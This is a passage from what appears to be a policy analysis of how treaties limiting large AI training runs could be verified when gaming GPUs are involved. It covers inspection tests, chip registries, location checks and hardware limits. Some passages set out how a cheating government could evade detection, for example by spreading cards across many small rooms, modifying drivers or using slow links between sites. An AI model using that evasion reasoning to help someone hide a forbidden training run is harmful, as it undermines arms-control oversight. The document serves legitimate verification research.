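At $400 each, Condor's consoles would have cost about $700,000, only a third of the system's total cost. Khanna found that housing consoles can cost more than the consoles themselves. The Air Force began to break up Condor in late 2012 and offered him all of its consoles. He took 400, but renovating a laboratory to power and cool them would have cost over $500,000, so he put them in a refrigerated shipping container for $30,000.

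### Why these jobs suited consoles

The certificate search needed very little communication. In the usual method for such searches, each computer starts from its own random numbers and only occasionally reports a result to a central list, where a match between two results gives the answer. If a console breaks down, the others can continue, and the search slows slightly.

Simulations of black holes need more communication between consoles, but still not much. The program typically covers the region around the black hole with a grid of points and gives each console one block. A point's next value depends only on the points near it, so consoles with neighbouring blocks exchange just the edges. At each step, a console with a block of 1,000 by 1,000 points would update a million values and send about 4,000. Quantum chromodynamics also uses a grid, with four dimensions instead of two. Image processing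 is even easier to divide, since different consoles can process different pictures.

Training a large model doesn't divide this way, because every weight can depend on all the data in the batch. With data parallelism, each card sends 28 gigabytes per step for the earlier 8-billion-parameter model, which would take almost four minutes through a PlayStation 3's network port. A single layer of that model also takes over 400 megabytes at 16 bits, more than the console's main memory.

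The console clusters therefore leave open whether gaming cards could train a large model. But they show that a small team can build a powerful computer from shop-bought hardware when the work is easy to divide, and that a government laboratory may choose to do so even if it can afford something else.

### Folding@home on consoles

Sony also let PlayStation 3 owners donate their consoles' spare time to Folding@home, a protein-simulation project. The project became the first computing system to pass 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second, and 74% of that speed came from PlayStation 3s, according to Moss.

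More than 15 million consoles took part over five and a half years and contributed over 100 million hours. If both figures are right, the average console ran for less than seven hours in total, and the project had the equivalent of about 2,100 consoles running continuously. An inspector who multiplied the number of participants by the speed of a console would have overestimated the project's average computing power by a factor of several thousand.

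Most console owners who joined Folding@home soon switched off or lost interest. This didn't matter because the project's jobs don't depend on one another, but it would matter in a training run.

### Sony removes Linux

Sony had a financial reason to dislike clusters, because it sold the early PlayStation 3s at a loss and needed to earn the money back from games, which a laboratory with hundreds of consoles would not buy. The slimmer model of 2009 came without the option to install Linux. On 1 April 2010, Sony issued a software update that removed the option from older consoles too, citing security. A few months earlier, a hacker had announced that he had used Linux to break into the console's protected system.

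Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online games service, but clusters didn't need it, so existing ones kept running. Condor came into use after the update because the Air Force had already bought its consoles. But laboratories could no longer count on finding suitable replacements for broken consoles, let alone the hundreds needed for a new cluster. Better GPUs would probably have replaced console clusters within a few years anyway.

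Sony could do this because it controlled the whole machine. The PlayStation 3 was designed to run only software Sony had approved, and Linux was an exception Sony had chosen to make. A gaming card goes into a PC its owner controls, where Linux and general-purpose programming tools are normal. Nvidia can write restrictions into its driver and licence, but an owner can keep using an old driver or modify part of a new one, as the tiny corp did to enable direct transfers between RTX 4090s.

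In February 2021 Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a gaming card with a limit meant to halve its speed at mining Ethereum. The next month Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the limit, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it on other restricted cards too. A limit on AI training would be harder to design, because games now use the same matrix arithmetic to sharpen their images.

Nvidia has more control over cards it hasn't sold yet than over the millions already in use. It left NVLink off the RTX 4090, for example, and no driver can add it. A treaty that relied on the manufacturer could probably make future gaming cards worse at training, but existing cards would keep working much as they do now.

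## Legitimate large holdings and how to test an owner's explanation

Many of the cards already in use are kept in groups of hundreds, nearly always for an ordinary reason. China alone had 122,600 internet cafés and e-sports hotels (hotels with gaming PCs in the rooms) at the end of 2025, according to industry figures in Shunwang Technology's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). Most of these businesses probably use cheaper cards than the RTX 4090, but an inspector looking for a secret cluster would still have many honest explanations to check.

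### Who has hundreds of cards

Few owners publish how many cards they have, so even the documented cases need some guesswork. Shunwang sells management software to cafés and also runs games for them remotely, using cards in other buildings. It has over 350 machine rooms in nearly 200 Chinese cities and can run 58,000 sessions at once, or about 166 per room. If every session had its own RTX 4090, the cards in an average room would draw 75 kilowatts, and the company would have more than the 47,000 cards needed for a GPT-4-sized training run.

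The real number of high-end cards is probably much lower. Shunwang's cloud business earned 58 million yuan in the first half of 2026, or about 1,000 yuan per session. At that rate, an RTX 4090 bought for 16,000 yuan would take eight years to pay for itself, so the sessions probably run on cheaper cards or share cards. Still, from the outside this business looks a lot like the cluster a cheating government might spread across hundreds of small rooms.

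Animation studios send scenes to render farms, which calculate the finished frames. Super Renders Farm's *렌더링용 GPU 서버 대여* says the company still has mostly CPU servers but recently added many machines with RTX 5090s. Customers can pay per frame or rent a whole machine and run what they like on it.

The clearest case among university researchers is the MEPipe cluster, whose 64 RTX 4090s draw up to 29 kilowatts. Universities also use GPU clusters for work other than AI. *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群* (武, 2025) describes one for experimental physicists, who have petabytes of data and an analysis method that needs huge amounts of matrix multiplication. They chose AMD's software over Nvidia's partly because Nvidia cards had become too expensive.

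Former mining sites have the power supply and cooling for thousands of cards. Ethereum stopped rewarding miners in September 2022, which left the sites' owners looking for other work. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, started as an Ethereum miner and had moved into AI before then. Resellers can have large stocks too. The Chinese data centres that sold off converted RTX 4090Ds were holding large numbers of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

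Rental markets are the hardest to count because the cards belong to other people. AIEEV, a South Korean company that rents out idle cards, has tested its software with over 100,000 connected machines, according to VentureSquare's *Connecting idle GPUs to reduce AI infrastructure costs*. That was a technical test, so it doesn't mean 100,000 machines are for rent.

### Gaming by day, AI by night

South Korean internet cafés, known as PC bangs, have been losing customers to mobile games. In 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Implementing AI Training 104 Times Faster Using Idle PC Bang GPUs* described the empty seats and suggested using their GPUs with StellaTrain, the program for training over slow connections. By then a service called gcube was already testing renting out the idle cards. gcube now offers everything from RTX 3090s to H100s, and lists training, fine-tuning, inference and video rendering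 as uses.

The start-up AIEEV is working with a company that manages PC bangs (gaming cafés) and hopes to use the idle cards in about 4,000 of them. It wants the cards only for inference. Its chief executive says inference needs just a few GPUs, while training a large model needs thousands. AIEEV set a target of 100,000 consumer cards worldwide by 2026. These are plans, and they don't show how many cafés have joined.

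The mixing of gaming with other computing work is further along in China. Shunwang runs games, AI inference, film rendering and scientific computing on the same pool of machines at different times of day. ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era* reports that PPIO, another Chinese company, processes more than 130 billion tokens a day on over 3,900 scattered nodes. It is unclear how many of those nodes have gaming cards. Aethir built its GPU network for cloud gaming and then switched its focus to AI, its co-founder told Reynolds (2025) in *Aethir's Mark Rydon*.

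The same is happening in homes. Akash (2026) opened its rental market to people with an RTX 4090 or 5090 in a desktop or laptop. TechNode, a similar service, claims that rented work yields within about a millisecond when the owner returns, so one PC could switch between a game and an AI job many times in an evening. NVIDIA's *Sparks Fly* (2026) announced PAIR, software that links several gaming PCs in a house for AI work. According to SiliconANGLE, it runs on cards as old as the RTX 20 series and gives jobs to whichever machines are idle. Finding AI software on a gaming PC therefore means very little.

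Large holdings may also sit unused. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* cites an estimate that Chinese AI data centres used only 32% of their available card-hours in the first half of 2024. Some buyers had hoarded accelerators as an investment. Others advertised clusters of 10,000 accelerators that were spread over several sites, or that were in one building but never worked together on one model. An inspector can conclude even less from a room full of gaming cards, because those cards, unlike the accelerators, can also be used for games.

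### What each explanation predicts

If the treaty only forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, training isn't a violation in itself. A thousand RTX 4090s at 30% utilisation would do about a sixth of that in a year, so one site would need roughly 6,400 cards to break the limit on its own in that time. An inspector is therefore looking for either a very large site or a smaller one that pools its cards with other sites.

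The table shows the pattern one could reasonably expect from each business, based on how the work is done rather than on measurements.

| Holder | Power over a day | Customers and displays | Paid software | Host memory and network | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet café | evening peak, low before dawn | a seat and screen for every card | billing and café management | 16 to 32 GB per PC, ordinary Ethernet | PC fans and room air conditioning |
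| Cloud-gaming room | evening peak | players elsewhere, no screens | game streaming | moderate memory, fast internet connection | server cooling |
| Render farm | full for days, then quiet | studios and advertisers, few screens | commercial rendering programs | large memory, fast link to storage | server cooling |
| University | uneven, busy before deadlines | many named users, few screens | often none | often large and fast | server cooling |
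| Mining site | flat for months | no visitors, income from a mining pool | usually none | little memory, very slow links to the cards | open frames and large fans |
| Reseller | almost none | buyers and deliveries | stock control | none in use | none |
| Rental market | follows customers' jobs | many unrelated renters | billing platform | varies | varies |
| Sustained large training | flat for weeks, with short dips | none needed | none needed | about 90 GB per card, constant traffic between servers | full heat load day and night |

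The 90 gigabytes per card comes from RoundPipe's memory use and a 410-billion-parameter model. Other methods may need less.

### Strong and weak signs

The amount of host memory in a café's PCs is a strong sign of whether they are used for large-model training. A hundred PCs with 32 gigabytes each have 3.2 terabytes in total, well short of the 8.2 terabytes that one copy of that model needs. A café owner who has installed several hundred gigabytes in each PC should be able to explain why.

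Power use is much weaker evidence, because some cafés are busy all night. AsiaNews' *Old Zhang and the new rise of Internet cafés in China* describes one in Zunyi where people with nowhere else to sleep paid 0.6 yuan an hour. Sixth Tone reported on a man who had spent every day and night for nearly a year in a café's 0.6-yuan seats, earning money by playing other people's game accounts. Renting idle cards to AI companies also uses power during quiet hours.

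However, a café can be full without its GPUs drawing full power. League of Legends, which runs well on cheap PCs, took 36% of playing time in South Korean PC bangs in 2025 (Nam, 2026, *LoL most popular 'PC bang' game of 2025*). If every card in a café draws maximum power for weeks, the load probably doesn't come from customers, though it could come from inference rather than training.

Screens are becoming less useful as a sign that GPUs serve a café. Shunwang says it is moving cafés' computing into remote machine rooms, in line with a government pilot scheme. An inspector who visits such a room will find cards without screens or customers, and will have to check the cafés it serves.

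A working cryptocurrency mine has the same flat power curve as a training run. But miners often connect each card through a single PCIe lane, which has a sixteenth of the normal bandwidth, and give the host computer very little memory. Upgrading both the connections and the memory would be a strong sign of a new use, though not necessarily a forbidden one. Mining pools pay in proportion to the calculations a miner has done, so their payment records are good evidence that the cards were busy mining.

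Render farms are harder to tell apart from training sites by their equipment, so the traffic between servers is a better test. Each server can usually render its own frame with data from central storage, while servers that train one model have to keep exchanging results. Inspectors could also compare invoices with running time. A farm that keeps 100 cards busy for a 30-day month uses 72,000 card-hours. If its customers' jobs account for only 60,000, the owner needs to explain the other 12,000, which is equivalent to about 17 cards running all month.

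Traffic between servers is also a useful check in a cloud-gaming room, where players' sessions exchange little data with one another. It is less useful at a university or a rental company, where lawful training produces the same traffic, so the inspector needs job records there. One customer who rents every machine for months deserves a closer look, but an honest start-up might do the same. A university cluster with 64 cards is too small to matter unless it is working with many others.

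A reseller's cards can't be used for training while they are in boxes. Sales records can show whether the stock is being sold or held for later.

An inspector can learn little from a site's cooling, because 100 RTX 4090s at full power produce 45 kilowatts of heat whatever they are calculating. Fast network cards in a café are suspicious, but a site without them could still be training a large model, because pipeline parallelism sends relatively little data between machines. An owner's evasiveness isn't strong evidence of a secret training run, because some owners with no connection to one will have broken Nvidia's driver licence or bought smuggled cards.

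Records from outsiders are generally more reliable than the owner's account. Shunwang says its main products cover over 70% of China's e-sports venues, and its café package includes real-name billing. In South Korea, N Media Platform collects the playing-time data that Nam reports. An inspector with access to one café's figures could check whether people were playing there at four in the morning.

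### Two hundred false alarms

Suppose a country has 10,000 lawful sites with large numbers of gaming cards and five sites that are breaking the treaty. A test that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of lawful sites would flag, on average, 4.5 violators and 200 lawful sites. Although the test sounds accurate, only about one in 45 flagged sites is breaking the treaty.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's, but the errors are often related. For example, a café that runs AI inference overnight might fail both a power test and a software test. The last row of the table below assumes that half of the lawful sites flagged by the first test fail the second for the same reason.

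| Testing | Lawful sites flagged | Violators flagged | Chance that a flagged site is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 200 | 4.5 | 2.2% |
| Two independent tests | 4 | 4.05 | 50% |
| Two tests with shared causes of error | 102 | 4.05 | 3.8% |

The second test should therefore measure something different from the first, such as host memory after a power alarm. Each extra test also lets some violators through.

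Five sites is a rather artificial number for a large run on gaming cards. If 47,000 RTX 4090s were divided among five sites, each would hold 9,400 cards, and the cards alone would draw 4.2 megawatts per site. Few cafés or render farms come close to that size, so an inspector could start with the largest electricity users and ignore most of the 10,000 lawful sites.

If the government instead used 530 rooms with 88 cards each, the same test, still catching 90%, would flag 477 of them along with the 200 lawful sites, so about 70% of the alarms would be real. The test would probably catch far fewer than 90%, because spreading the cards out makes each room look more ordinary. But even at 10% it would flag 53 rooms, and inspectors would need to recognise only a few of them to start looking for the rest.

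### What inspections would cost the innocent

Most of the people affected by these checks would have done nothing wrong. If each of the 200 wrongly flagged sites were a café with 300 visits a day, a month of customer records would cover 1.8 million visits. With real-name billing, the records could show who was there, how long they stayed and perhaps whether they had nowhere else to sleep. A government could easily use the records for purposes unrelated to AI.

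Businesses also have secrets to protect. A render farm may have scenes from an unreleased film, a rental company has its customers' code and models, and universities have unpublished results. Owners may reasonably fear that a foreign inspector will pass these to a competitor.

Inspectors can avoid much of this by starting with information that doesn't identify anyone. They can check hourly electricity use and the number of occupied seats without customers' names, and count memory modules and network cards without opening a file. An independent auditor could compare invoices with card-hours and report only the difference. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement, called managed access, that lets a site cover sensitive equipment and put away confidential papers before an inspection. The drawback of these limits is that the least intrusive evidence is often also the weakest.

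Homes are a harder case. Akash describes a plan by Nvidia, the energy company Span and the homebuilder PulteGroup to put cabinets of RTX PRO 6000 cards on the outside walls of new houses. A company owns those cabinets, so inspectors could deal with the company and check them without going indoors. A gaming PC rented out at night may do the same work, but checking it means entering the owner's home or searching their computer.

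## Why chip-by-chip verification struggles with gaming cards

None of the main proposals for verifying AI agreements through chips would track the card in an ordinary gaming PC. Their designers leave these cards out partly to protect privacy and partly because almost every step, from deciding which chips count to checking what they compute, is harder for a gaming card than for a data-centre accelerator.

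### What the proposals say about gaming cards

Shavit covers only specialised accelerators, excluding gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. He accepts that inspectors can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size because some hardware is unmonitored. He suggests that if gaming cards became practical for large runs, inspectors could look for data centres instead of chips, governments could regulate the fast switches that connect servers, or manufacturers could retrofit the cards for monitoring.

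CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module for data-centre chips that would block the chip unless it had current software and a valid operating licence. It adds that "some limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs may be useful" if governments bring those cards under export controls. The United States already controls exports of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 to China, with an exception, so that condition is at least partly met. CNAS would rather have chipmakers make gaming cards less like data-centre chips, so that the cards don't need such mechanisms.

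*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes secure processors that would check or enforce rules on AI chips. It expects that gaming cards "can simply be exempted", provided governments make some effort to limit their use in large clusters and prevent stockpiling. One reason it gives is that too few gaming cards exist for a large stockpile. There may be too few to catch up with the leading AI companies, but there are enough to break a fixed limit, since about 2% of the world's RTX 4090s could in theory do a training run the size of GPT-4's.

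*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a problem in which inspectors have to look for groups of only 100 gaming cards. The draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, sets a limit low enough to raise this problem.

### Sixteen H100s in gaming cards

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit used in most examples so far. Governments would also have to put every "covered chip cluster" in a declared, monitored facility. A covered cluster is a group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. It is unclear whether gaming cards meet the draft's definition of an AI chip, but under its notes, any chips that could train or run AI count once the group is large enough.

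How many gaming cards that takes depends on the measure.

| Card | Cards needed to exceed 16 H100s by TPP | By 16-bit training speed | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 112 | 223 | 54 |
| RTX 4090 | 48 | 96 | 54 |
| RTX 4090D converted to 48 GB | 54 | 108 | 27 |
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 76 | 41 |

The draft adds up the total processing performance (TPP) of the chips. By that measure, 48 RTX 4090s slightly exceed 16 H100s, which have a combined TPP of 253,184. Matching the training speed of those H100s takes 96 RTX 4090s, because the RTX 4090's TPP is based on a faster mode than the one used for training.

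Negotiators could switch to measuring training speed, but for most of these cards the change would matter less than the table suggests, because the memory limit would apply first. For example, 54 RTX 4090s have more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes. The memory limit also applies early to converted cards, provided that inspectors know about the conversion.

The draft treaty argues that its limit would hardly affect individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Forty-eight RTX 4090s cost only $77,000 at list price, which is still a lot for a hobbyist but not for a business. The 64-card cluster used for MEPipe would have needed to be in a declared facility. Taken literally, the rule would also apply to an internet café with 161 basic gaming cards, because at 8 gigabytes each they would together exceed the memory limit. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses.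 An exemption for cafés would be easy to write, but inspectors would then have to check that each exempt business really was a café.

### Registering cards and following their owners

Counting gaming chips at the factory is relatively easy. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processors for both the H100 and the RTX 5090, so the same inspectors could count both. Shavit wants them to follow each chip from the silicon wafer through cutting and packaging to its first owner, and to record a permanent ID in a directory. The number of high-end cards is also manageable, since Nvidia and its partners sold about 660,000 RTX 5090s a year on the middle estimate, far fewer than Nvidia's accelerators.

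Gaming chips are hard to track after they leave the factory. Most accelerators go to data-centre operators, but a gaming chip goes to a card maker, then usually to a distributor, a shop and a gamer, who may sell the card to a stranger a few years later. If each of the world's 4.2 million top gaming cards changed hands once every four years, the directory would need about 2,900 updates a day.

MIRI's draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves an AI chip, and the treaty's technical body has to approve the move. A cloud company could comply, but few people selling an old graphics card online would, even if they knew about the rule.

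Conversion workshops can also make the directory inaccurate, because the serial number on a gaming card identifies the card, not the processor. When a workshop moves the processor to a narrower circuit board, the sticker with the serial number stays on the old board. The directory might still show an RTX 4090 in a gamer's bedroom when its processor is running in a server. If the workshop puts a new number on the new board, the directory could count one processor as two cards.

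An ID in the processor itself would survive the move. Nvidia's driver already reports one for each GPU, and it doesn't match any label on the card. Inspectors would need a list from the manufacturers showing which processor went into which card, and they would have to switch a card on to read its ID. They would also need protection against a modified driver that reported a false ID.

Repairs also make the records less reliable, because repair shops take processors and memory from dead cards to fix others. To address this, the draft treaty counts broken AI chips as working until inspectors have witnessed their destruction, and bans the sale of salvaged parts without permission. A data centre could collect its failed accelerators for an inspector, but applying the same rules to gaming cards would ban a normal repair trade and make it an offence to throw away a dead card.

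### Confirming where a card is

Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely by timing its answer to a signal. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer comes back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Measurements from several places narrow down the location. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, estimates that the check is accurate to about 50 miles and argues that a software update would be enough to add it.

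Locating a chip to within 50 miles is useful for export controls, which mostly depend on which country the chip is in, but much less useful for finding a cluster. A circle with that radius covers about 13 times the area of Greater London, so 48 cards in one room would look the same as 48 cards in 48 homes.

The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key, or another computer could answer for it. Nvidia builds this kind of protection into recent data-centre chips but doesn't advertise it for GeForce cards. A data-centre chip that stops answering is suspicious because its owner paid for it to run all day, but a gaming card can't answer while its PC is off, which is much of the day.

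Nvidia has a location system called Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA (2026) presented as a way for customers to monitor and optimise large groups of GPUs. Customers install a program on each server that sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that the system couldn't switch a chip off and was voluntary, so smugglers could choose not to install it.

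Nvidia has since made it less voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings better access to scarce chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

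Nvidia Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs so far, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations as compatible, which leaves out the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell card, but the requirement to use the system applies to companies that rent out AI accelerators, not to gamers.

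Nvidia can impose this because neoclouds depend on it for their next accelerators. Somebody who has bought a gaming card in a shop needs only a driver from Nvidia, and old drivers keep working. The Chip Security Act, a US bill first proposed in 2025, would require location checks on exported chips, but its supporters say they mean it only for data-centre GPUs, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

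### Inspecting cards and what they compute

If a complete directory did exist, inspectors could get by with surprisingly few visits. Suppose a secret run used 47,000 of the world's 2 million RTX 4090s, or 2.35%. The chance that a random sample of s cards misses all of them is

(1 − 0.0235)ˢ.

Inspectors who sampled 97 cards would have a 90% chance of picking at least one from the secret run. This simplifies Shavit's calculation, which also allows for the chance that a chip hasn't saved any evidence.

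But the calculation assumes that inspectors can find the 97 cards. Some owners will have sold theirs without telling anyone, and a few will have thrown them away. Shavit suggests an investigation when a company loses a large number of accelerators, which should be rare. Missing gaming cards would be so common that an inspector could learn almost nothing from one. Most of the visits would also be to people's homes.

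The inspector then needs evidence of what the card has been used for. Shavit's snapshots of model weights help only if the owner has also recorded every training run. A gamer has no such records, and the card's memory mostly holds images from games. Saving private data from millions of PCs to find a few secret clusters would be hard to justify.

The hardware isn't ready either. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make data-centre chips secure enough. New gaming cards could use the same technology, and many multiplayer games already rely on a security chip in the PC to stop cheating. For existing cards, Shavit suggests permanently attaching each one to a host processor that would do the monitoring. This would require finding the cards first, and it would be very unpopular because gamers often replace the card and keep the PC.

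Off-chip checks are more promising because they don't rely on features of the card. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* discusses devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure power use, and whistleblower programmes. Once inspectors had located a room of RTX 4090s, they could use the first two there almost as easily as in a room of H100s.

### Limits built into the card

A manufacturer could instead make gaming cards bad at training, so that inspectors could ignore them. Nvidia tried something similar when it limited Ethereum mining on the RTX 3060. In May 2021, it extended the limit to new RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate". By August, one mining program had raised these cards from half their full mining speed to about 70%, and by May 2022 another had restored full speed.

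The limit therefore lasted about a year on those cards. It never affected cards sold earlier, and Nvidia left the RTX 3090 unrestricted. Developers of mining software defeated it. A government trying to break a treaty would have more money and engineers than they did, and it would need to succeed only once.

The limit on 32-bit accumulation has held up much better, and nobody has publicly removed it from the RTX 4090 in the four years since the card came out. But it only halves training speed, and every speed estimate here already accounts for it. Nvidia could restrict future cards further without upsetting many gamers, as the RTX 5090D showed.

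IAPS points out that Nvidia also has a commercial reason to do this, because weaker gaming cards push businesses towards more expensive products. IAPS warned that this incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only way to sell to Chinese AI companies. The RTX Pro 5500 orders suggest the warning was sensible, although that is a workstation card. Nvidia now has an incentive to make cards below the export limit as good at AI as it can.

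*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware could also restrict how many accelerators can be connected together. This makes sense for NVLink, which exists only to connect GPUs. But a gaming card has to exchange data with its host computer over PCIe to work at all. The host can then send the data anywhere, and the card can't easily detect whether it is going to the screen, the disk or another card.

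Removing NVLink and disabling direct transfers made gaming cards harder to pool, but RoundPipe and MEPipe worked around both. A much lower PCIe speed would hurt training more, and eventually games as well.

The strictest limit would be to make gaming cards run only approved software, as consoles do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* raises this idea and suggests a small tax on more flexible cards, which would steer most buyers towards the restricted kind. After several years, that might reduce the number of cards in shops that are useful for training. It would do little to stop a government, which could pay the tax or buy old cards.

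### Targeting clusters instead of cards

The best reply to these difficulties is that training a large model takes thousands of cards, along with power, cooling, networks and staff, so inspectors can look for clusters and ignore single cards. How well this works depends on the size of the cluster.

The table assumes RTX 4090s at 30% utilisation, which nobody has demonstrated with thousands of gaming cards.

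| RTX 4090s in one place | Power for the cards | H100s that draw the same power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 kW | 64 | 6.4 years | 64 years |
| 5,000 | 2.25 MW | 3,200 | 47 days | 15 months |
| 50,000 | 22.5 MW | 32,000 | 5 days | 47 days |

MIRI's draft gives rough judgements of how hard it is to find data centres of different sizes: 100,000 H100s would be easy to find, 10,000 probably also fairly easy, 1,000 is uncertain, and fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. These judgements partly depend on power use, so a gaming cluster should be about as visible as the number of H100s in the third column.

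By that standard, inspectors should find 50,000 cards on one site, because the cluster would need a large electricity connection, around 6,250 servers and people to repair them. Any of those people could reveal the cluster's existence.

Inspectors would probably miss 100 gaming cards in an office building, but this hardly matters because those cards would need over six years to reach even MIRI's lower limit. Fine-tuning an existing model on them would take much less time, so a treaty that also restricted fine-tuning would be harder to verify.

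A cluster of five thousand cards is the difficult case. It would use as much power as a small factory and could break MIRI's limit in under seven weeks. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it from electricity records, but perhaps not before the run had finished. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would have over a year to find it. A higher limit therefore makes verification easier, because the cluster has to be larger or run for longer.

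Splitting the cards between linked sites weakens the reply further. If 5,000 cards were in 50 rooms of 100, each room would look like a small business. Every room would still exceed MIRI's cluster limit, so any undeclared room would be a violation, and finding one could lead inspectors to the others. The rooms would also share buyers, technicians and network connections. If each card failed once a year, technicians would have to handle about 14 failures a day across the 50 rooms.

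The draft treaty counts separate groups of chips as one cluster if they have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if they work together on the same job. The bandwidth test alone wouldn't be enough, because groups that synchronise infrequently can train a model together over slower connections. A group training a 290-billion-parameter model this way might send 1.2 terabytes every six hours, which takes about 15 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The second test legally covers such groups, but inspectors would need to learn what the groups were computing to apply it.

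The draft also limits memory to make this kind of distributed training harder. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 1,280 gigabytes it allows can hold the weights, gradients and optimizer data of a model with at most 80 billion parameters. However, the draft counts only accelerator memory. Gaming servers that use offloading keep most of this data in the host computers' memory, so the limit should include that memory too.

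Shavit's suggestion to regulate fast switches has a similar weakness. It could help with a single site built like MEPipe's, with 100-gigabit connections between servers, but it would help less with rooms that exchange updates over ordinary business connections. Many lawful data centres also use the same switches.

### What each kind of coverage would cost

A treaty could cover all graphics cards, only new high-end cards, or only concentrations of cards. The costs in the table below assume $10 to register a card, $5,000 to inspect a site once a year, and 10,000 sites. All three figures are guesses, so the table shows only relative scale.

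| What the treaty covers | Number | Yearly cost | Main gap | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new graphics cards | 44 million a year | $440 million | cards already sold, and unreported resales | nearly everyone who buys a gaming PC |
| New high-end gaming cards | about 660,000 a year | $6.6 million | the 4.2 million top cards already in use | enthusiasts, professionals and shops |
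| Concentrations of cards | 10,000 sites | $50 million | small rooms that nobody has linked | cafés, universities, render farms and rental companies |

Covering every gaming card makes little sense. Most of the money would be spent on basic cards that are nearly useless for large training runs, and resales would soon make the register inaccurate. Including cards that people already own would cost far more and require the cooperation of well over 100 million households and businesses.

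Registering only new high-end cards is cheap, but it takes a long time to become useful. After one year of sales at the RTX 5090's rate, the register would contain about one in seven of the top cards, and a secret run could use unregistered ones for years. If an inspector found a cluster, registered processor IDs could still help trace who sold the cards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers recalling old cards impractical and concludes that restrictions on new ones wouldn't be worth their cost. That seems right for restrictions on use or sale, but a simple factory record of processor IDs costs much less.

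Inspecting concentrations of cards focuses effort where a violation would have to happen and leaves homes alone. The main choice is how many cards a room can hold before it is subject to inspection. At 30% utilisation, performing 10²⁵ FLOP in a year takes about 6,400 RTX 4090s. If inspectors ignored rooms with fewer than 48 cards, a violator would need at least 137 such rooms. If they ignored rooms with up to 500 cards, 13 would be enough. But the lower limit would subject many more cafés and universities to inspection.

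Sales checks could help find some of the cards that inspectors would miss in small rooms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests asking distributors to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. If a stockpiler was buying a tenth of the world's RTX 5090s each month, a random sample of 22 of that month's cards would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the stockpiler's. If the stockpiler was buying 1%, the sample would need 230 cards. Tracing a few hundred cards a month is affordable, but many honest sales could be traced only to a reseller or a cash buyer. Inspectors would therefore have to look for several untraceable cards from the same distributor.

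All these options become weaker as training methods improve. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5,000 cards today would take about 560 in two years and about 60 in four. The draft acknowledges that home computers could then become dangerous, and calls monitoring them "certainly not morally desirable". It proposes restricting research into more efficient training, including training spread across many sites. Much of the research on training with gaming cards, including MEPipe, RoundPipe and DiLoCo, is already public.
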